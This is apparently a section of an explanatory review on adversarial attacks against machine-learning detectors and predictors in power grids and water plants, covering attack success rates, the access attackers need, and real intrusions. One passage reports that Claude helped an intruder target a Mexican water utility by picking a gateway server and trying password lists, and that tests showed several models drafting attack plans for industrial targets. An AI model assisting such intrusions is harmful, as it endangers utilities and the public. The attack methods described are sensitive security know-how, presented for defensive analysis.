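Researchers have also attacked other stability predictors. *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids* lists an earlier attack that used a generative network.

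### Relays and detectors of false data

A protective relay disconnects a faulty line within a fraction of a second, with no time for anyone to review the decision. A line current differential relay compares the current at the two ends of a line. If i₁ and i₂ are the currents flowing into the line from either end, then on a healthy line

i₁ + i₂ ≈ 0,

because whatever enters at one end leaves at the other. During a fault, current escapes between the two ends and the sum grows. The relay trips when the size of the sum exceeds a threshold, which rises with the total current.

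The reading from the far end arrives over a communication link, so someone who falsifies it could disconnect a healthy line. Engineers have proposed a learned detector as a safeguard. Whenever the relay is about to trip, the detector classifies the readings as a real fault or as false data, and blocks the trip if it finds false data.

Saber and colleagues tested four such detectors on simulations of a small local grid, with 23,040 cases of false data and 25,560 real faults. Their attacker is more restricted than most, able to alter only the far-end readings, which must both pass the detector as a fault and meet the relay's own condition for tripping. The attack still succeeded in 99.74% of cases against a multi-layer perceptron, the simplest of the four networks. The rate was about 50% against an LSTM network, which processes readings in sequence, about 35% against a convolutional network,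 and about 10% against a residual network, which is much deeper. A 2026 conference abstract with the same title, by Abdelsamie, Maheshwari and colleagues, gives a success rate above 99.7% "for some models", but in the full results only the perceptron reaches that level.

All four detectors had accurately separated ordinary false data from faults, and they ranked in the same order on clean data as under attack. Someone who chose the detector with the highest clean accuracy, the residual network, would therefore also have chosen the most robust. But its lead on clean data was slight, and no one could have predicted from the clean scores that one detector would miss a tenth of the attacks and another almost all of them.

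Each step in this experiment could be as large as half the largest reading in the sample. Changes of this size matter less here than in stability prediction, because the readings were already false and the attacker only needed them to resemble a fault.

Detectors of false measurements in the wider grid can fail even more completely. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) evaluates three detectors trained on classical false data injection, then tests them on false readings generated by neural networks. The table gives their F1 scores on a 14-node grid.

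| Attack | Multi-layer perceptron | Support vector machine | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Generated by a deep network | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Generated by an autoencoder | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Generated by a network combining reinforcement learning and a GAN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

On a 118-node grid, both the perceptron and the support vector machine scored 0.00 against all three generated attacks. The conventional residual test flagged between 1% and 5% of the attacks on the two grids, at or near its false-alarm rate on normal data. The trained detectors had seen only the older kind of attack in training, which must explain part of their failure. Whatever the cause, an operator who relied on the scores in the first row would be just as vulnerable to these attacks.

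Some demonstrations are weaker evidence. *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (2025) reports that accuracy at separating attacks from normal operation fell from 77% to between 47% and 69%, but its procedure trains new models on the altered data, so the figures mix the effects of evasion and poisoning. The original model's precision and recall also imply that about 81% of the test cases belonged to one class, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate than the original model.

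### Why small changes are enough

In the earlier weighted sum of 100 readings, small changes added up because they all pushed the same way. With more inputs the effect grows. Suppose a stability predictor computes such a score from 3,900 voltage samples, for example 100 from each node of a 39-node grid, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every sample by 0.02 in the direction of its weight moves the score by

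3,900 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.78.

With random signs, each change moves the score by 0.0002 up or down, and the typical total is

√3,900 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.012.

If the model predicts "unstable" whenever the score is above zero, and the current score is 0.5, the attacker can lower it by more than enough to change the prediction. Random errors of the same size would almost never change it, because they would have to add up to about 40 times their typical total. Shifting the score by 0.78 with random noise would typically require changing each sample by about 1.25 per unit, which is more than the normal voltage.

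In general, coordinated changes have √n times the effect of random ones, where n is the number of inputs. That is 10 times the effect for 100 inputs and about 62 times for 3,900. Adding sensors can therefore make a model more tolerant of noise without making it less vulnerable to attack. The noise comparison by Ardito and colleagues fits this pattern.

An attacker who controlled only half of the samples would still move the score by 0.39. *On credibility of adversarial examples* gives roughly half of the nodes as a rule of thumb for effective attacks on a 39-node grid.

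For small enough changes to its input, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. The example also shows that even a simple model can be vulnerable, and experiments support this. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, trained two kinds of classifier to distinguish a loss of load from a loss of generation on a synthetic 500-node grid. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve, while gradient boosting usually combines many decision trees. Logistic regression is simpler and easier for engineers to interpret, but it was also easier to fool.

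Natural errors can also be correlated if they share a cause. A fault in a common clock, for instance, could shift many readings at once. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) warns that learned protection systems will have to handle atypical inputs that unintentionally resemble adversarial examples, and calls for research to prioritise robustness. On that view, testing models against attacks would be useful even to an operator who doesn't expect any.

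### Which errors matter most

Anyone who argues from the rarity of attacks is treating all errors as equally serious. A false warning of instability may lead an operator to check the grid unnecessarily or disconnect customers as a precaution. But if a predictor labels an unstable grid as stable, the needed corrective action never starts, as in the automated design by Islam and colleagues.

Suppose a power grid goes through ten dangerous disturbances a year, and its predictor misses 1% of them through ordinary error, or one every ten years on average. Now suppose an intruder waits for one of these disturbances and has a 60% chance of hiding it. That single attempt adds 0.6 expected misses, as many as ordinary error produces in six years. If the predictor runs once a second, the intruder may have altered only a handful of more than 30 million inputs that year. The share of altered inputs is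 therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how often a capable attacker gets into position.

Some dangerous conditions are also easier to hide than others. On the western US data, Cheng and colleagues measured the average change needed to make their most robust classifier label an event as normal. The average was 3.2 for an oscillation, 5.2 for a generator event and 9.1 for a line event, on the same scale. Accuracy under attack, averaged over all events, would not show that difference.

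For the relay detectors, however, accepting false data as a fault is worse than missing an event, because it makes the relay disconnect a healthy line. An evaluation should therefore report each type of error separately and state how the equipment would respond.

Fault detectors have a similar problem even without an attacker. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) criticises the usual metrics, such as accuracy and F1, because they do not account for the different consequences of false and missed trips. In its tests, false trips after a fault had cleared occurred in only about 0.12% to 0.16% of time windows, but because each episode contains many windows, unwanted trip signals appeared in 11.3% to 19.1% of episodes.

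### Whether this is only a problem for image models

One objection is that adversarial examples are peculiar to image recognition and that researchers have wrongly carried them over to cyber-physical systems. An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph independently, while voltages and power flows must obey physical laws. Zhang and Yau (2023) acknowledge in *CoRE* that attackers of a grid face constraints that have no counterpart in image processing, so the vulnerability of stability models needs its own analysis.

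The criticism applies to some of the best-known work. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, observes that one analysis of voltage stability, apparently by Ren and colleagues, follows the pattern of image research and accounts for nothing specific to power systems except the dataset. The figures from image research also don't carry over directly. In their 2025 experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one event classifier usually fooled a different one less than 40% of the time, whereas rates between different image networks can exceed 60%. They suggest this is because sensor data differ too much from images in dimension and distribution. An attacker who has only a substitute model would therefore do worse against a grid than the image literature implies.

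None of this shows that grid models are safe. The linear example contains no images, and the logistic regression that Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar fooled is not a vision model. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* describes a black-box attack on industrial fault classifiers in which the attacker may alter only one variable, whereas an image attack can alter every pixel. In other experiments, attacks on event classifiers had to keep the noise realistic, and attacks on relay detectors had to satisfy the physical condition for a trip without changing the local readings. Such constraints made attacks less successful in some cases, and only about one attempt in ten succeeded against the residual network. But under the same constraints almost every attempt succeeded against the perceptron, so engineers can't assume that physical restrictions will protect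 a model they haven't tested.

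## The case that attacks should be judged by what they demand of the attacker

How often a capable attacker can carry out an attack depends on how much access it requires, and many demonstrations assume a lot. In a typical experiment, the researcher has the model, its training data and every input, and can change any input with no time pressure. Critics have long objected that few real attackers have this much access. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urged researchers to base their threat models on attacks on real systems, such as spammers misspelling words that filters look for. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that the adversarial examples most common in the literature are not a significant concern for real deployments.

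Song, Tan and colleagues make the most detailed version of this argument for power grids in *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid* (2021) and its longer follow-up, *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*. They accept that the attacks work and ask what an attacker would need to carry them out. An attacker can look at a road beforehand and design a sticker to mislead a car's lane detection, but nobody can know beforehand exactly how the voltages across a grid will move after a fault. Song and colleagues warn that applying every worry from computer vision to the grid "may hinder innovations".

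### Six attacks and four kinds of access

Song and colleagues simulated the standard 39-bus New England grid. In each run, a short circuit at a random bus lasted between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds and ended when one or two lines disconnected. Each of the 6,536 resulting trajectories contains 3,900 numbers, which are the voltages at all 39 buses sampled 100 times in the second after the short circuit ended. They trained a convolutional network on 4,536 trajectories to label the grid stable or unstable, and it was right in 99.5% of 1,000 validation cases. Its few errors were all missed instabilities.

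They then attacked the network on 1,000 further cases with six methods. Four compute a new change for each input: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner method. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the Carlini-Wagner method uses numerical optimisation to search for a small change. The other two methods are universal: the fixed perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and a universal adversarial network, which generates changes that work on many inputs from random numbers.

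For each method, they worked out the least access it needs, of four kinds:

- read access to the true voltages as they arrive
- write access to the voltages, at some number of buses
- knowledge of the network's internals
- access to its training data

Song and colleagues give the last two little weight. Both are static, so a patient intruder could steal them once, for instance by deceiving an employee. Someone who obtained only a working copy of the predictor could use it to train a substitute. Read and write access are harder to get because the attacker needs them in real time, during a disturbance.

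An attacker who can alter every reading achieves little without a method for choosing the changes. When Song and colleagues added random changes of up to 0.2 per unit (20% of nominal voltage) to every reading, the network was still right in 99.3% of cases. The fast gradient sign method, with the same limit, cut accuracy to 45.4%, worse than a coin toss. The researchers drew the random changes from a standard normal distribution and clipped them at the limit, so about 84% of the readings moved by the full 0.2. The two sets of changes were therefore nearly the same size and differed mainly in direction.

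### The rule of thumb about half the buses

To find out how many buses an attacker must control, Song and colleagues restricted the change d with a mask M:

x′ = x + M ∘ d.

M has a 1 for every reading from a compromised bus and a 0 everywhere else, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. With 20 compromised buses, the attacker can alter 2,000 of the 3,900 numbers. The table gives the accuracy that remained when the attacker also knew the network's internals.

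| Attack | Needs live readings | Accuracy, by number of compromised buses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Yes | 84.2% with 15, 45.5% with 20 |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | 95.4% with 15, 57.6% with 20 |
| DeepFool | Yes | 15.2% with 30, 8.0% with 35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 15.5% with all 39, little effect with fewer |
| Universal perturbation | No | 99.2% with 20, 50.0% with 25 |
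| Universal adversarial network | No | 99.2% with 15, 62.8% with 20 |

Most of the damage appeared abruptly once the attacker had compromised around 20 buses. Song and colleagues derive from this their rule of thumb that an attacker must compromise about half of the buses. The fixed universal perturbation needed somewhat more. Keeping the network secret from the attacker made DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner ineffective, but it didn't help much overall because the two universal attacks worked about as well as before.

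A weighted sum shows why the drop is so steep. If every reading has a weight of size w, an attacker who controls l buses can move the score by 100 · l · w · ε. An input whose score lies a distance s from the boundary changes its label once

l > s / (100 · w · ε).

If most inputs lie at similar distances, most labels flip at about the same l. Under the formula, halving the permitted change ε also doubles the number of buses needed. The limit of 0.2 per unit was generous, because Song and colleagues count voltages as recovered when they return to within 10% of nominal, and each false reading could be off by twice that margin. An attacker making smaller changes to be stealthier would need more than half the buses.

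However, an attacker who picked the most influential buses might need to compromise fewer than were needed in the experiment. Song and colleagues always compromised the first l buses in a fixed order, because there are more than 635 million ways to choose ten from 39. The rule also applies only to this type of predictor. The relay attacks by Saber and colleagues, for example, needed only the readings from one end of a single line.

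### Why universal attacks are more credible

An attack computed for one input can't begin until the attacker has the whole one-second trajectory. The attacker must therefore intercept the links from all the buses, hold back the true readings, compute the change and pass on the false readings before anyone notices a delay. If the links are encrypted, the attacker also needs stolen keys or an undiscovered flaw in the encryption. Song and colleagues don't rule out such attacks but consider them much less credible.

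A universal attack doesn't require reading the measurements first, because the attacker prepares the change in advance and adds it to whatever values arrive. The attacker can do this on the communication links or by interfering with the sensors, which Song and colleagues describe as delicate work. They point out that classic false data injection has the same structure, because the vector Hc doesn't depend on the current state of the grid either. They conclude that universal attacks and false data injection deserve equal concern, and that the worst credible outcome is a fall in accuracy to about 50%, rather than the fall to 8% that DeepFool caused.

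The comparison is convincing for read access but less so for write access. Liu, Ning and Reiter needed under 1% of the meters in their largest test grid, while the universal attacks needed half the buses or more. False data injection, however, requires an up-to-date H. The universal perturbations worked across simulated cases with different lines disconnected, so an attacker using them would have less information to keep current.

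An accuracy of 50% also doesn't determine what would happen to the grid. If the two classes were equally common, a fixed change that pushed every case towards "stable" would result in 50% accuracy, and so would one that pushed every case towards "unstable". The first would hide every instability, while the second would disconnect customers unnecessarily.

Song and colleagues also consider an intruder inside the control centre's network, who could alter all the measurements at once. They call this attacker "ill-motivated", because such an intruder could simply change the predictor's output. This is persuasive when the output triggers an automatic action, as in the design by Islam and colleagues, since nobody compares the output with the readings first. It is less persuasive when staff can see both, because a verdict of "stable" beside collapsing voltages would make an operator suspicious,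 whereas falsified voltages might support the false verdict. Song and colleagues also assume that an intruder who can change stored measurements can change the prediction software too, but a utility may run the two on separate machines under separate accounts.

### What attackers are known to do

If misleading a model is as demanding as Song and colleagues suggest, attackers should prefer easier methods, and evidence from other fields suggests that they do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, followed up a remark by industry participants at a research seminar that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

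A cybersecurity company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a working phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022, the detector's classifications were uncertain for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to sort by hand. The vast majority differed from everything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the rest and found decades-old evasion tricks. Because the sample includes only pages with uncertain classifications, it would miss a well-made adversarial page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence.

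Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers use the wrong measures of what an attack demands. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning they found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The usual measure is the number of queries an attacker sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A real attacker might well prefer the faster solution. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

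Other work from the same period is broadly consistent with theirs. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examined well-known "real-world" attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Academics had staged some of them without malice, and others would not have achieved what a realistic attacker wants. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that any attacker has used gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can't normally query such software.

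A stability predictor in a control room also doesn't accept queries from outsiders, so an attack that needs a thousand queries is hard to carry out unless the intruder has stolen a copy of the model. Even for models that do accept outside queries, published success rates may be too high. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested black-box attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than research papers had reported, which it attributes to common mistakes in those papers.

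However, attackers can evade a model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the ones that work best and repeats. This is still a search for adversarial examples, though it uses no gradients. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion than readers may take from it.

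### Intrusions into power and water systems

Phishing and spam are cheap, constant and mostly done for money, so they may be a poor guide to sabotage. Intrusions into energy and water systems are more relevant, and several are well documented.

In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors used stolen passwords to take over the operators' controls. They opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, malware that could issue commands in the grid's own communication protocols opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. In both cases the intruders operated the equipment directly and did not need to trick software into doing it.

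The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 were broader. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes intrusions at more than 30 sites. At wind and solar farms, intruders got in through remote-access devices that did not require a second proof of identity, then used default passwords to damage the equipment that links each farm to its grid operator. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. At a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, intruders stole information over several months before trying to erase the plant's computers, but security software blocked the attempt.

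An attack on a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 people, became known later. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruders reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile network that both sites used. They explored its systems for about a week and then stopped its controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored operation quickly, and customers didn't lose heat.

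Analysts disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

In July 2026, hackers attacked water utilities in the United States. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that utilities in several states switched to manual operation and some told residents to boil their water. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) put the total at hundreds of US water facilities and thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.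 The devices were reachable from the open internet. The attackers locked some operators out and quietly altered machinery settings.

None of these intrusions is known to have targeted a learned model, which supports the claim about motive. Even attackers with months of access, and possibly state backing, chose to erase files, stop controllers and open breakers.

The same cases weaken the claim that access is rare. In Poland the intruders controlled remote terminal units, which supervise a substation and exchange data with the grid operator. They might have been able to falsify readings instead of destroying the devices. Song and colleagues assume that an attack takes more effort with every additional bus. But CERT Polska notes that operators commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, and parts of the attack appear to have been automated. With one password that works everywhere,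 an intruder needs little more effort to reach the thirtieth site than the second. Still, these were wind and solar farms, and CERT Polska reports that the grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped generating. Compromising half the buses of a national transmission grid would be a much larger undertaking.

The lack of known attacks on learned models is also weaker evidence than it looks, partly because such an attack could go unrecognised. The second heat plant first blamed its shutdown on an error by contractors who were doing maintenance at the time, and resets and damage to devices then destroyed many of the logs. A single wrong answer from a stability predictor is less noticeable than a stopped turbine and could easily be mistaken for ordinary model error.

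Attackers also have no reason to fool a model that isn't in their way, because it only advises staff or was never installed. The intruders who changed settings at water plants evidently wanted to avoid notice, at least for a time, so a good anomaly detector would have given them a reason to evade it. Past incidents are therefore better evidence about plants without such detectors than about the plants that domain studies propose to build.

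### Whether AI makes access cheaper

Language models now help intruders break into systems. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. The unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan and carry out much of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but Claude identified a server in the office network as a gateway to the plant's controls, singled it out as a valuable target and tried to log in with lists of likely passwords. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control system. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours, but it saw no new techniques specific to industrial equipment.

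In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a widely used family of industrial controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation.

Tests by the security company Frenos suggest that AI models can also help attackers plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to assemble the steps of an attack, in 2,520 attempts. Three models produced a complete plan about 90% of the time. The others did much worse, and the strongest US model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. Nobody carried out the plans. Frenos used a simple setup and expects that better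 tools around the models would have raised the scores.

Easier access to a plant helps attackers who sabotage it directly as much as those who mislead its learned models. Let A be the resources needed to get into the plant, S the further resources needed to sabotage it directly, and M the further resources needed to cause the same damage by misleading a model. The attacker compares A + S with A + M. If AI lowers A, both routes become easier and more people can attempt them, but the difference M − S stays the same, so attackers who preferred direct sabotage will still prefer it. The choice can change if S rises, for example because anomaly detectors begin to catch direct sabotage early, or if M falls.

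AI could plausibly lower M as well. An assistant that can explain an unfamiliar control system to an intruder could also help an intruder who has never trained a neural network build a substitute model from stolen data. Write access to half the buses during a disturbance is a different kind of requirement, and neither the Mexican intrusion nor the plans in the Frenos tests show that AI can provide that access.

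## The case for relying on physical checks, and how far they hold

An intruder who misleads a learned model must still evade the plant's other safeguards. Water, pumps and power lines obey physical laws, so a false reading may contradict a true one elsewhere. Many industrial controllers also run a rule checker, a program that raises an alarm when readings break fixed rules about how the plant behaves. Operators may have separate instruments, and they can often switch to manual control or shut equipment down safely. On this view, engineers should judge the safety of the whole system, and one fooled model matters little. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), who design attacks themselves, accept part of this argument in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They consider adversarial attacks "much harder to implement" in a plant than on images or audio,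 because of built-in defences such as rule checkers.

Suppose an attack gets past a learned detector 60% of the time and past a rule checker 12% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack gets past both about 7% of the time. An attacker will try to break that independence by looking for false readings that satisfy both. Most evidence on how hard this is comes from anomaly detectors for water plants.

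### How an industrial anomaly detector works

Attacks on real plants are rare, so engineers usually train these detectors on normal operation alone. Some detectors reconstruct: a neural network learns to reproduce the current readings, and does so badly when the readings are unlike anything in its training data. Others predict the next readings from recent ones. Either way, the detector ends up with an expected value x̂ᵢ for each of n readings xᵢ, and can calculate an average squared error:

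E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

The detector raises an alarm when E exceeds a threshold θ. A common choice for θ is the 99.5th percentile of E in the training data. Many detectors also average E over the last few time steps so that a single odd reading doesn't set off an alarm.

For example, suppose four readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, have errors of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02. Then E is 0.00045, well below a threshold of 0.002. If the first error grows to 0.2, E rises to about 0.01 and the alarm sounds. But in a plant with 82 readings and the same typical errors, one error of 0.2 would raise E only to about 0.0009, which is below the threshold, so the alarm would not sound.

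Other detectors add up errors over time instead. If rₖ is the gap between reading and prediction at step k, they update a running total,

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b),

and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b absorbs ordinary errors, so the total stays near zero in normal operation. A small error that persists will eventually trigger the alarm, provided it is larger than b.

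### Three sets of water data

Most of the experiments use the same three datasets. SWaT and WADI come from two real but small test plants in Singapore. The SWaT plant purifies about five gallons of water a minute, and its designers worked closely with engineers from the national water agency. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacks recorded there, including attempts to overflow or drain tanks, break pipes and stop filtration. BATADAL comes from a competition held in 2016 and 2017 and is entirely simulated.

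| Dataset | What it records | Normal operation | Operation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six-stage treatment plant, 51 signals every second | 7 days | 4 days, 36 attacks |
| WADI | Distribution network with reservoirs and consumer tanks, about 120 signals every second | 14 days | 2 days, 15 attacks |
| BATADAL | Simulated distribution network, 43 signals | 1 year | 14 attacks |

### Hiding an attack when only some sensors can be altered

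In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) assume that an intruder has already interfered with the plant and wants to hide it. The intruder falsifies readings on their way from the controllers to the supervisory computer where the detector runs. Here the intruder misleads the model in addition to sabotaging the plant directly, whereas the earlier comparison treated the two as alternatives. The Stuxnet malware set a real precedent when it changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and falsified the reported readings to avoid notice.

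They compared three ways of hiding an attack. Replay repeats readings recorded on a normal day. The white-box method searches for readings that the detector will accept. The black-box method uses a second neural network, trained only on recorded normal data, to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table gives the detector's recall on attack readings, so lower recall means the attack was better hidden.

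| Readings the attacker can alter | Method | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those from one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those from one controller | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those from one controller | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those from one controller, with no view of the rest | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

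Physical relationships between sensors obstructed replay. On WADI, replaying the readings from one controller achieved almost nothing, presumably because they contradicted true readings from elsewhere. In a separate BATADAL test, replaying only some of the sensors usually raised recall above 0.60, so the attempt to hide the attack made it easier to detect. Replay became effective there only when it covered 40 of the 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, but this is too general, because in their own result for one BATADAL controller, replay cut recall to 0.36.

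The other two methods took the relationships into account and needed far less access. On WADI, altering 4 of 82 sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12, a much smaller share than the half of all buses that Song and colleagues found necessary to attack a grid stability predictor. The black-box attacker needed only 16 hours of recorded WADI data to reduce recall to 0.24 when it could alter every sensor.

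Song and colleagues doubted that an attacker could compute a new change for each input in time. Their predictor used a full second of voltages at once, whereas a water detector checks readings as they arrive and the process moves slowly. The black-box method took 5 milliseconds per time step on WADI, which records once a second. Erba and colleagues also tried the method on the running plant, repeating five of the manipulations in the WADI dataset. The detector caught most of these manipulations when they weren't concealed, but none once the researchers altered the readings to conceal them. The attacker could change every sensor in that live test, so it confirms that the method is fast enough, but not that it works with limited access.

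Even without concealment, the detector missed about a third of the attack readings on WADI and 40% on BATADAL, so an operator would already have had reason to want other safeguards.

### Detectors that learn less physics than supposed

A detector trained on a plant's data should learn something about how the plant works. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested this by feeding detectors readings that no working plant would produce. The false readings were each sensor's long-run average repeated without change, random noise with the sensor's usual average and spread, or a replay of old data. None required any knowledge of the process or the detector.

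They tested four detectors from leading security conferences. The table gives recall when the attacker could replace all the readings that the detector used.

| Detector | No concealment | Constant readings | Random noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern of one sensor (SWaT) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Uses rules extracted from data (BATADAL) | 0.47 | below 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
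| Forecasts one sensor from its own past (BATADAL) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | below 0.01 |
| Compares three sensors at two points in time (simulated SWaT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Constant readings defeated three of the four detectors. The failure of the rule-based detector is the most instructive, because its rules describe real relationships in the plant. The rules are conditional. For instance, if a pump changes in a certain way, a level should change in a certain way too. If every reading stays constant, no condition is ever met, so the detector classifies a plant that appears to have stopped completely as normal. Reporting impossible states for pumps and valves had a similar effect, since no rule covered those states. An attacker didn't need to control all the sensors, since constant readings on 4 of the 43 reduced recall to 0.01.

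The detector that forecasts a single sensor detected full-strength random noise because the readings fluctuated more than the physical process could. Halving the noise reduced its recall to below 0.01, although the readings were still physically implausible.

The fourth detector withstood every attack tried except a replay of all its inputs. To find out why, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it with less information. When it could compare the three sensors at only one moment, constant readings fooled it completely. All three kinds of false reading fooled it completely when it had one sensor at two moments. Its resistance therefore came from checking relationships across sensors and over time together. This result is only modest evidence for physical checks, because the detector covered three sensors in a simulator and nobody tried an attack designed for it. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild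 two of the other detectors from published descriptions, and the originals may have performed somewhat differently.

These results partly support the case for whole-system safety. Erba and Tippenhauer acknowledge that a person could spot the false readings, and a simple check for sensors that never change would presumably catch the constant ones. But the results undermine the more specific assumption that a detector trained on physical data acts as a physical check. Three published detectors did not, and their original scores did not reveal this.

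### What rule checkers add

A rule checker contains physical knowledge that engineers have written down. The checker for SWaT has 23 rules, which typically link a sensor to a pump or valve. Under one rule, if the first tank's level is at or below 500 millimetres, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later.

Jia and colleagues tested this checker together with a learned detector that predicts the next readings and adds up its errors over time. They assumed an insider attacker who knows the detector fully and can alter the data passing between the sensors and the controllers. They used a variant of the fast gradient sign method, which made readings taken during an attack look normal and normal readings look like an attack.

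| Change to the SWaT data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.40% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sensors by 1% | 52.38% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Sensors by 10% | 48.78% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Sensors by 10%, plus pump and valve states | 28.84% | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The fall from 89.40% to 28.84%, the figure most likely to be quoted, is due mainly to false alarms. The detector still flagged 84% of the attack records, almost as many as before, but only 12% of its alarms were correct. That would suit an attacker who wanted operators to stop trusting the detector. Changing the sensor readings by 1% and leaving the pumps and valves alone would hide sabotage better, because it cut the detector's recall to 0.53.

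The rule checker then caught 88.12% of the attacks that had altered everything. On those that evaded the rules, the detector's accuracy was 86.11%. Multiplying the two failure rates suggests that under 2% of the altered records both passed the rules and misled the detector. Jia and colleagues call rule checkers "very effective and necessary". However, the published precision and recall imply that 80% to 90% of the remaining records were attack records, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been about as accurate.

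Protection also depended heavily on a few of the 23 rules. One rule, which links a single sensor to two pumps, accounted for 71% of the detected attacks, and seven rules were never violated.

The attack had changed pump and valve states without regard to the rules. In a further experiment, Jia and colleagues let the attacker search for combinations of states that the rules would accept. The attacker couldn't read the rules but could test whether a given set of data passed. The detector's accuracy on data that passed then dropped to 39.56%, so the rule checker had protected the detector only against an attacker who ignored the rules.

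In practice, attackers would struggle to find out what passes the checks. Every failed attempt on a live plant risks raising an alarm, which is why Erba and colleagues did not allow their black-box attacker to query the detector. An insider might have a copy of the checker to practise on, but an outsider would first have to steal one. The attack that passed the rules produced mostly false alarms. Recall was 0.76, so the attack hid only a little more sabotage than the detector would have missed anyway.

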